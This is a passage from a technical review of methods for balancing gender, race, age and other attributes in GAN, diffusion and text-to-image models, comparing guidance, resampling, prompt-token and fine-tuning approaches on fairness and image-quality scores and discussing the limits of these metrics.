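*Debias Anything* reran the method on the same model, using hard labels and correcting the gender and eyeglasses counts with CLEAM. The table shows both sets of scores converted to the share of the smaller group, which assumes that the original scores also came from hard labels.

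| Smaller group | Original, unguided | Original, guided | Rerun, unguided | Rerun, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 37% | 47% | 32% | 47% |
| Black faces | 26% | 42% | 7% | 37% |
| Faces with glasses | 32% | 49% | 3% | 37% |

In the rerun, guidance raised the shares of the two rare groups much more than the original scores suggest, but both stayed well below half. The CLEAM correction explains little of this difference, because the new classifiers correctly labeled at least 96.6% of each group. The FIDs of the guided images hardly changed, at 50.1, 52.0 and 50.5.

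For pairs of attributes, the main results only average the separate scores for each attribute. For example, the unguided FD for gender and race together is 0.256, the mean of the separate scores of 0.178 and 0.334. A sampler could therefore do well on this measure while producing only white women and Black men.

In a supplementary test that counts combinations of attributes, distribution guidance reduced the imbalance by 67% for gender and race, 69% for gender and eyeglasses, and 47% for all three. The absolute values are hard to interpret because one score in a related table is 1.444, which exceeds the maximum possible Euclidean distance between two sets of shares (1.414).

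Parihar and colleagues also used the method to make training data for a race classifier. They added 9,000 generated Black faces to a set of 10,000 white and 1,000 Black faces, and accuracy rose from 76% to 91% for Black women and from 70% to 91% for Black men. Accuracy fell by about 2 points for white people. They did not compare this with reweighting the original photographs, so the benefit of the generated faces is uncertain.

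### Resampling the starting noise of a diffusion model

The noise mapper of Gerych and colleagues, a small network trained to produce latent codes that yield equal groups, also works on a diffusion model if the starting noise determines the image. Standard diffusion sampling adds fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise can lead to a young face in one run and an old one in the next, and it makes little sense to sort starting codes by the age of the resulting face. For example, if every code had between a 5% and a 30% chance of producing an old face, no choice of codes could raise the share of old faces above 30%.

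Gerych and colleagues therefore used DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding noise, so that each starting code always leads to the same face. The latent space then divides into regions by group, as it does for a GAN.

They balanced three age groups (up to 29, 30 to 49, and 50 or over) in a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ. The last column gives the largest share any one age group could have at each KL divergence.

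| Method | KL from uniform | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.411 | 78% |
| Latent editing | 0.525 | 83% |
| Noise mapper | 0.130 | 58% |

The mapper removed 68% of the divergence, compared with 40% for race in ProGAN. This does not show that diffusion models are easier to balance, because the attribute, the number of groups and the classifier all differed. The paper names only one age classifier, which supplied the labels for the mapper and apparently also counted the results. The paper reports no image quality for this test.

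Gerych and colleagues edited the latent by moving the starting noise in a straight line, which made the imbalance worse. Parihar and colleagues, by contrast, almost perfectly balanced gender with a fixed edit to the network's internal features. There is little reason to expect age to follow a straight line through pure noise. The internal features describe a partly formed face, where simple directions are more likely to correspond to visible attributes.

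MaGNET and polarity sampling are missing from the comparison because the Jacobian of a diffusion model is difficult to compute.

### Steering towards rare images

Like MaGNET, minority guidance, from *Don't Play Favorites* (2023), favours rare images without using demographic labels. It adds noise to an image, removes it with the diffusion model, and scores the image by how much it has changed. Unusual images change more because the model makes them more typical. A classifier learns to predict this score from noisy images, and its gradient steers the sampler towards a chosen level of rarity.

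The method produced more brain scans with severe atrophy and more images of unusual bedrooms. But "minority" here means a region of low probability, so the method cannot set the share of any group. For example, an unusual pose or background can make a picture of a white woman less probable than an ordinary portrait of a Black man.

*Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models* (2024) needs no classifier because it computes the rarity score during sampling, and it saves time by applying guidance only at some steps. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) starts from amplified noise instead of using guidance. It also found that applying the GAN truncation trick directly to diffusion models gave only marginal gains in rare images.

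### Guidance from a text description

*Debias Anything* needs no attribute labels. The user describes the groups in two phrases, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". An image-text model called SigLIP 2 places text and images in the same space, where the difference between the two phrases' positions gives a direction for gender. A small adapter uses the diffusion network's internal features to estimate where the finished image will lie in that space. The adapter took 4.2 hours to train and then works for any attribute.

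At each step, the method ranks the batch along this direction and assigns the top half to one group and the bottom half to the other. It then pushes each image further towards its assigned group. Unlike distribution guidance, it keeps pushing after the batch is balanced, which should prevent androgynous averages but may make the faces more stereotyped.

The tests on CelebA-HQ used two guidance strengths. They also included Score Guidance, which steers part of each batch towards eight example images per group. Each cell gives FD and then FID:

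| Method | Gender | Race | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.257 / 54.9 | 0.606 / 62.8 | 0.666 / 73.9 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.043 / 50.1 | 0.182 / 52.0 | 0.187 / 50.5 |
| Score Guidance | 0.001 / 64.7 | 0.012 / 65.4 | 0.075 / 66.8 |
| Text description, weaker | 0.057 / 50.7 | 0.159 / 54.2 | 0.183 / 45.4 |
| Text description, stronger | 0.008 / 50.7 | 0.008 / 58.2 | 0.065 / 59.8 |

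At the weaker setting, two sentences do about as well as 2,000 labelled photographs. At the stronger setting, the share of faces with glasses reaches 45%, but FID is 14 points higher than at the weaker one. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little.

In the paper's sample images, every guided face is centred and turned to the front, a loss of variety that FD cannot detect. An extra term that rewards images for changing when noise is added and then removed restores some of the variety. Its measured effect was small in a test on eyeglasses with another model, where the effective number of distinct images rose from 6.47 to 6.72 and recall fell from 0.682 to 0.673.

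In the same model, strong guidance towards eyeglasses also changed the gender balance. It raised the share of faces with glasses from 7% to 39%, but reduced the share of the less common gender from 43% to 26%, which an evaluation of glasses alone would have missed.

### Optimising the whole sampling path

Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, avoid early guesses about the final image by finishing the images first. Their method runs the sampler to the end, measures the batch's group shares, and traces the error back through every step. It then adds a small correction $u_t$ to each step and repeats the process about ten times, minimising

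$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\bar p)+\frac{\rho}{2}\int_0^T\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt$$

The second term keeps the corrections small, so that the faces stay close to what the model would have produced anyway. These are the results for a diffusion model trained on FFHQ:

| Attribute | FD before | FD after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (3 groups) | 0.25 | 0.028 | 50.7 | 48.6 |
| Gender (2) | 0.052 | 0.009 | 50.7 | 48.4 |
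| Race (4) | 0.65 | 0.038 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| All three (24) | 0.308 | 0.061 | 46.3 | 41.3 |

With all three attributes, each of the 24 combinations should make up 4.2% of the output, and the method reduces the typical gap from 6.3 to 1.2 percentage points. It works about as well on a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion, reducing FD for the 24 combinations from 0.359 to 0.050.

However, the same classifier both steers the images and counts the groups. Repeatedly following a classifier's gradient can change its prediction without changing what a person would see, so these scores need confirmation from human labels or an independent classifier. The samples were also small, with about 1,000 images per test.

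### How guidance compares with GAN resampling

The only direct comparison comes from Parihar and colleagues, who also ran MaGNET on StyleGAN2. MaGNET reduced FD by 13% for gender and 2% for race, and slightly increased it for eyeglasses, while distribution guidance in the diffusion model reduced FD by 72%, 66% and 94%, respectively. This is weak evidence about GANs in general, because MaGNET uses no labels and was never among the best methods for balancing groups. The two generators were also trained on different photographs, and Parihar and colleagues warn against comparing the FIDs.

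A fairer comparison would be with the latent mixtures of Tan and colleagues, which brought eyeglasses in StyleGAN2 to within 1.7 percentage points of an even split. The gap was 13 points for distribution guidance in the rerun and 4.6 for the stronger text-based setting. But StyleGAN2 started with glasses on 16.5% of its faces and the diffusion model with 3%, so guidance had the harder task. Results for race are even harder to compare because researchers have divided it into two, four or six groups.

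| Method | Labels needed | Extra work per image | Most groups balanced at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Attribute classifier | Images to discard | No fixed limit |
| Latent mixtures (GAN) | Attribute classifier | Almost none | 8 |
| Noise mapper | Attribute classifier | One smaller model | 10 |
| Distribution guidance | 2,000 labelled images per attribute | A linear layer at each step | 8 |
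| Text-based guidance | A sentence for each group | A gradient through part of the network at each step | 4 |
| Path optimisation | Attribute classifier | About 30 to 40 times ordinary sampling | 24 |

The four groups for text-based guidance are racial groups, which *Debias Anything* steered towards equal shares in a text-to-image model. The compute figure in the last row is based on an estimate by Luan and colleagues that a backward pass takes two to three times as much compute as a forward pass. Each of the ten rounds therefore takes as much compute as generating three or four ordinary images.

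Rejection often takes less computation than path optimisation. With $K$ groups, the rarest of which has share $p_{\min}$, rejection generates $1/(Kp_{\min})$ images for each one it keeps. In the CelebA-HQ diffusion model, this is 1.6 images for gender and 17 for eyeglasses. For four racial groups, path optimisation would save computation only if the rarest group's share were below about 0.8%. The advantage of path optimisation is clearer when many attributes are combined, because some groups may then almost never occur.

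A GAN is also faster. Even if it had to discard 16 of every 17 faces, it would need only 17 passes per usable face, while the diffusion model in these tests needed 50 for a single image. The passes may take different amounts of compute, but rejecting most of a GAN's samples can still be competitive with efficient guidance.

With guidance, a user can change the target from 50% women to 20% by changing one number. Latent mixtures offer the same flexibility, but a noise mapper needs retraining for each new target. Retraining the generator can still give better results. When Kim and colleagues corrected an unbalanced CIFAR-10 model, guidance lowered FID from 12.99 to 12.55, while their retrained model reached 11.51. Their version of guidance also needed two networks at every step.

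Image quality is hard to compare because the reference photographs and sample sizes differ. FID is also a questionable measure of quality for guided images. Razafindralambo and colleagues substantially lowered it by guiding a model directly towards the Inception features of real photographs, without clearly changing the pictures. Guiding a model towards other learned features might unintentionally produce some of the same reduction in FID.

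None of these experiments measured variety separately for each demographic group. Unlike exact rejection, each form of guidance changes some faces more than others, so it may reduce variety within groups. Comparing the men in a guided sample with the men the same model produces without guidance could show how much is lost.

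## Balancing text-to-image models at generation time

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt, so a user can request a woman's face directly instead of first finding which latent codes produce one, as an unconditional GAN requires. The easiest way to balance the output is therefore to add each group's name to the prompt in turn and generate the same number of images for each. If the model always follows the prompt, the groups' shares are exactly equal and no images need to be discarded.

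The images may still differ from those that rejection sampling would keep. For a prompt $T$ and $K$ groups, the two methods sample from

$$q_{\text{named}}(x)=\frac1K\sum_a p(x\mid T+a),\qquad q_{\text{rejection}}(x)=\frac1K\sum_a p\big(x\mid T,\;h(x)=a\big)$$

where $T+a$ is the prompt with the group's name added and $h(x)$ is the group that the image shows. The two are equal only if naming a group changes nothing else in the picture, and often it does. *BiasIG* reports a test with SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of the Stable Diffusion XL model (SDXL). For the prompt "tennis player", 50.9% of the images showed women. The share was 56.3% after adding "White", 40.0% for "Black", 35.3% for "East Asian" and 21.9% for "South Asian". Drawing equally from these four prompts would balance race but lower the overall share of women to 38%.

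Some attributes, such as skin tone, are also hard to describe in words, and models do not always follow their prompts. In the same benchmark, models generated images of a white husband with an East Asian wife but failed to generate an East Asian husband with a white wife. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to specify the group.

### Small changes in wording

Even without correction, the balance of a text-to-image model's output depends heavily on the exact prompt. Teo and colleagues hand-labelled about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, for four prompts with nearly the same meaning, each beginning "A photo with the face of". The last column is calculated from the shares.

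| End of the prompt | Women | FD from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 0.444 |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 0.387 |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 0.337 |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 0.068 |

Replacing "an individual" with "a person" in the prompt lowered FD by 85%, more than many debiasing methods achieve. With roughly 500 images per prompt, the margin of error is about 4 points. When two prompts started from the same noise, the person's gender sometimes changed while the pose stayed the same. Prompts containing "person" also produced more smiling faces.

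*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* describes a way to find such effects automatically. A language model writes a prompt $s$ word by word, with instructions not to mention gender or race. Small classifiers read the image model's internal activations and estimate how likely the picture is to show a chosen group $a$. The search looks for prompts that maximise

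$$\log P(s)+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(a\mid s,\text{noise}_i)\Big)$$

The first term keeps the text natural, and the second, averaged over $K$ noise samples, favours the chosen group. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% of the images for "artist" showed men. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" gave 84% women. Newer models have the same weakness, and on SDXL the search found prompts that gave up to 95% men.

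### Fair Diffusion

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, leave the prompt as it is and add the group as a second instruction during denoising. At each step, a text-to-image model normally predicts the noise twice, once with the encoded prompt $c_p$ and once without, and then exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$. Fair Diffusion adds a third term:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t)\big]+\gamma(z_t,c_e)$$

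For gender, a simplified version of this term is

$$\gamma=\pm\, s_e\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,\text{“female person”})-\epsilon(z_t,\text{“male person”})\big]$$

A coin toss for each image decides the sign, so half the images move towards "female person" and half towards "male person". Weighting the coin 70/30 would target a 70/30 split. The method requires no classifier, but the two extra noise predictions double the number of passes through the network.

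Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "A photo of the face of a", followed by one of more than 150 occupations. They generated 250 images per occupation and counted a share of women between 46% and 54% as fair. Without Fair Diffusion, the images for 56% of the occupations were more skewed than the model's training data. With it, the median share of women fell within the fair range both for occupations that lean female in the training data and for those that lean male. The faces changed gender while most of each picture stayed the same.

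Some occupations still varied, and part of this must be chance. With 250 independent coin tosses, each gender's share has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, so even perfect guidance would leave nearly a fifth of the occupations outside the fair range. Assigning exactly 125 images to each gender would remove this variation, but it would not fix unequal success rates. If guidance towards "male person" always worked but guidance towards "female person" worked only 80% of the time, the output would be 40% women.

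Fair Diffusion also depends on how its instructions are worded. Other phrasings of the gender instruction worked less well, and instructions for non-binary people gave unstable results. "Dishwasher" was an outlier because the model interpreted it as the appliance. In practice, Fair Diffusion would look up occupations in a list prepared in advance, so it would not correct any that were missing from the list.

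Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, instead steer sampling away from regions of latent space associated with a biased concept. They applied this to gender, ethnicity and age in images of nurses, firefighters and CEOs. Two people inspected 1,200 of the images, so the evaluation did not rely on an attribute classifier alone.

### Learning the words from photographs

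*ITI-GEN* (2023) describes groups with pictures instead of words. The user supplies a few dozen photographs for each category, such as each skin tone, and the method learns three artificial words, or tokens, to add to the prompt. CLIP places text and images in the same space. For two categories, let $\Delta I$ be the direction from one set of photographs to the other, and $\Delta P$ the direction between the two extended prompts. Training adjusts the tokens to minimise

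$$\mathcal L_{\text{dir}}=1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta P}{|\Delta I|\,|\Delta P|}$$

which is zero when the two directions are the same. The image model does not change. To balance the output, one uses each category's tokens equally often, and the same tokens can also work with new prompts.

The photographs of two categories may differ in more than the intended attribute. If the smiling people also wear more jewellery, the tokens encode jewellery too. In *FairQueue*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that a moderate number of ITI-GEN's images were defective, showing dogs, several distorted faces or vague cartoons. For smiling and high cheekbones, which are easy to describe, prompts that simply named the attribute gave better balance and better images than ITI-GEN.

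They traced the defects to the first denoising steps, when the overall layout of the picture forms. The learned tokens drew the model's attention to scattered or irrelevant areas, and even words like "of" and "a" became unusually active. Starting with the learned tokens and switching to plain wording partway did not fix the defects, but the reverse order gave good images, so the tokens cause defects only in the early steps.

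Their fix, FairQueue, uses the original prompt for the first fifth of the steps and the learned tokens for the rest. Because the tokens then have less time to act, it multiplies the attention they receive, in the best case by about ten. These are some of the results on Stable Diffusion:

| Attribute | FD, ITI-GEN | FD, FairQueue | FID, ITI-GEN | FID, FairQueue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.006 | 0.006 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
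| Young | 0.013 | 0.016 | 82.9 | 75.3 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.014 | 0.025 | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| Smiling | 0.124 | 0.069 | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| High cheekbones | 0.318 | 0.005 | 86.4 | 79.7 |
| Gender and skin tone | 0.166 | 0.116 | 59.6 | 54.7 |
| Gender, age and eyeglasses | 0.257 | 0.208 | 65.2 | 61.5 |

FairQueue improved image quality in most tests, but it clearly improved balance only where ITI-GEN had done badly. For high cheekbones, ITI-GEN's score corresponds to a split of about 73/27, even with equal numbers of requests for the two categories. Balancing combinations of attributes remains difficult. When FairQueue combines gender, age and eyeglasses, each combination's share still typically differs from the equal share of 12.5% by 7.4 points. The typical gap was 2.3 points for Tan and colleagues' latent mixtures with the same attributes in StyleGAN2, although this was measured with a different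 classifier.

### Moving the starting noise

The closest relative of resampling a GAN's prior is the method of López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Directions*, which changes only the noise from which the diffusion model starts. To shift the output towards women, they generate 50 images of men and 50 of women and save the partly denoised latents at one step, for instance halfway through. A linear classifier then separates the two sets, which gives a direction $d_Z$. For any new prompt, they add this direction to the starting noise with a weight $\omega$:

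$$z_T'=z_T+\omega\,d_Z$$

With SDXL and $\omega=10$, the share of women in 100 images of a "doctor" rose from 0% to 52%. The share changed much less for other occupations, by 8 points for firefighters, 3 for engineers and 2 for librarians. A direction for skin tone had a much larger effect. It raised the share of Black men for the prompt "a photo of a man" from 8% to 95%, and the share of Black women for the corresponding prompt from 1% to 79%.

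These figures measure how far the output can move, not how balanced it is. Getting half Black men would require shifting about 48% of the images, since $0.48\times95\%+0.52\times8\%\approx50\%$. For firefighters, shifting every image would still leave very few women. Strong occupational stereotypes probably persist when the noise changes because the prompt already determines much of the image, whereas in a face GAN the latent code determines all of it. A larger weight would not solve this, because extreme values distort the image.

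López Olmos and colleagues may have succeeded where Gerych and colleagues' straight-line shift failed because they learned the direction of their shift from latents in which an image had begun to form. Their shift can still change the makeup of each group, as shifting the Gaussian can in a GAN.

### Fine-tuning for fairness

Retraining can be compared directly because it can start from the same model. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) adjusts Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that an ordinary prompt gives balanced results without guidance. During training, the model generates a batch of images for an occupation, and a classifier estimates each person's gender or race. The method then assigns each image a target group, matching the desired proportions with the least change. If eight of ten faces look male and the target is even, it assigns some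 of those eight to the female group, mainly the ones closest to the classifier's boundary. The loss pushes each image towards its target group, while other loss terms keep the faces realistic and the pictures close to the originals.

To apply this loss, one has to trace its gradient back through all the denoising steps. For the final latent $z_0$ and model weights $\theta$, the exact gradient has the form

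$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}=-\sum_t A_t B_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial\theta}$$

where $A_t$ is a number and $B_t$ contains products of derivatives from other steps. These products become enormous and erratic over many steps, and training fails. Shen and colleagues replace $A_t$ with 1 and $B_t$ with the identity matrix, which keeps each step's own gradient and drops the interactions. Training then works.

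The training set covered 1,000 occupations, and the test set covered 50 others. For each prompt, bias is the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. A gender bias of 0.67 means a split of about 84/16.

| Version | Gender bias | Racial bias (4 groups) | Combined (8 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Fairness sentence added to the prompt | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
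| Fine-tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The last gender score overstates the remaining bias, because with 60 images per prompt even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance. Correcting only race raised gender bias slightly, so here too the attributes need to be corrected together. The balance was less complete for 40 more natural prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", where gender bias was 0.32 and racial bias was 0.30.

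When gender was the only target, tuning both the image network (the U-Net) and the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, gave the lowest gender bias, 0.17. But tuning the U-Net could spoil skin texture and produce faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people saw as the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the text encoder instead, which gave 0.23. Learning five tokens to put before the prompt gave 0.24 without changing the model's weights, so a better input may provide much of the benefit of retraining.

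### Several methods on the same model

Developers often find that their own method performs best. *FairGen*, a 2024 text-to-image method unrelated to the medical method of the same name, reports FDs of 0.003 and 0.005 for gender, lower than those for ITI-GEN and the fine-tuned model. Two studies by other teams compare existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The *BiasIG* benchmark (2026) includes Fair Diffusion, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, and PreciseDebias, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt. It generates eight images per prompt and scores how closely the group shares $\mathbf p$ match a target $\mathbf q$:

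$$S=50\left(1+\frac{\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf q}{\lVert\mathbf p\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf q\rVert}\right)$$

With an even gender target, a model that drew only men would still score 85, so the distance from a perfect 100 is more informative than the percentage gains in the paper.

| Version | Score | Cut in distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.6 | – |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.2 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.3 | 42% |
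| PreciseDebias | 93.4 | 51% |

The prompt rewriter did slightly better than retraining, and both did much better than Fair Diffusion. However, the benchmark's targets are real-world proportions, taken from United Nations population data and American employment statistics. If 90% of the people in an occupation are women, an even split scores only 89 for gender. Where real-world proportions are uneven, the benchmark therefore gives lower scores to methods that aim for equal representation, as Fair Diffusion and the fine-tuned model do by default. The base model also matters, since the newer SDXL scored 89.3 without any correction, level with Fair Diffusion on the older model.

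*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* compares the fine-tuned model with DiffLens, an inference-time method from *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). DiffLens finds features in the diffusion model that correspond to particular groups and adjusts them during generation. In the table, "standard" prompts name an occupation in a fixed template, and "searched" prompts come from the automated search described above. An even split is 50% for each gender and about 25% for each of the four race categories.

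| Prompts | Group counted | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Men | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model | Men | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Searched, to favour men | Men | 91% | 76% | 67% |
| Searched, to favour women | Women | 66% | 42% | 71% |
| Standard | White people | 77% | 28% | 46% |
| Written by a language model | White people | 76% | 48% | 59% |
| Searched, to favour white people | White people | 82% | 40% | 60% |

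The first row shows why an average over prompts can mislead. The original model appears balanced because the occupations it draws mostly as men cancel those it draws mostly as women. The fine-tuned model is more genuinely balanced, since its bias is also low on individual prompts. DiffLens overcorrects, producing too few men on standard prompts. This general shift towards women may also partly explain why it does better on prompts that favour men.

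Fine-tuning clearly comes closer to racial balance. On standard prompts, DiffLens produced 46% white and 40% Black faces, leaving about 14% for all other groups. But the fine-tuned model had two advantages, since the standard prompts follow the template it was trained on and the classifiers came from its developers. Its share of white faces rose from 28% to 48% when a language model wrote more varied prompts, even without a search for biased ones. The prompts found by that kind of search differ between models, so those rows compare the models' weak points, not their responses to the same text.

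Neither study measures everything a user would care about. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls for benchmarks that cover bias, image quality, faithfulness to the prompt, unfamiliar concepts and side effects together. It found no standard benchmark for mitigation and no public code for some important methods. *BiasIG* tests whether ordinary models follow a prompt that names a group, but doesn't report that score for the debiased versions.

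### When the prompt already decides the group

A balanced mix is wrong for some prompts. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes how instructions to diversify output led models to misrepresent the Founding Fathers of the United States, and it introduces a benchmark for such historical errors. Fair Diffusion could make the same mistake because its coin toss does not depend on what the prompt implies. If its list includes "doctor", it could push half the images for "a male doctor" towards women unless a separate check prevents this.

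*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) distinguishes two failures: drawing the wrong gender when the prompt specifies one, and drawing a skewed mix when it does not. Tests find few errors of the first kind. *BioPro* (2025) reports that all the methods it compared nearly always produced the stated gender. Only the two that debiased successfully made any mistakes, in 0.1% and 0.2% of cases. These cases are easy because the prompt contains the word "man" or "woman". A prompt like "Founding Fathers" requires historical knowledge, and a low error rate on explicit prompts is no evidence that a method handles such prompts correctly.

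Debiasing should ideally leave the images for prompts unrelated to occupations unchanged. *LightFair* (2025), which fine-tunes the text encoder, compared six images for each of 16 prompts written by users. The images were almost identical to the originals, and those of Cristiano Ronaldo and Taylor Swift still showed the right person. Shen and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well images match their prompts. The score stayed at 0.39 after fine-tuning for gender and race, but fell to 0.36 when they added a sentence about fairness to the prompt. Text added to correct the balance can thus weaken the effect of the rest of the prompt.

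### Stereotypes within a balanced group

A model can generate equal shares of each group and still depict the groups differently. *BiasIG* compares pairs of prompts such as "rich" and "poor" and checks whether a group is overrepresented in one and underrepresented in the other. Its measure runs from 0 to 100, and values above 50 mean that the model changes the mix of people according to how flattering the prompt is. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 64.0. The three debiasing methods weakened the association but did not remove it, with scores between 55.9 (fine-tuning) and 58.3.

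The automated search found similar patterns within single occupations. Prompts that made Stable Diffusion draw male engineers described people lost in thought at a computer or concentrating on a design problem. One prompt that produced female engineers described someone "serving cake at a celebration" in a red dress. When the search favoured images of Black people, the prompts mentioned political campaigns and sport, even for artists and scientists.

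These associations between wording and group come from the uncorrected model, but methods that steer towards "female person" or add a group's name also rely on them. A model could produce equal numbers of male and female engineers, with the men solving problems and the women smiling at parties, and its FD would be zero. None of the group-share measures above would detect this, because they don't compare the clothes, expressions and activities of men and women generated from the same prompt.
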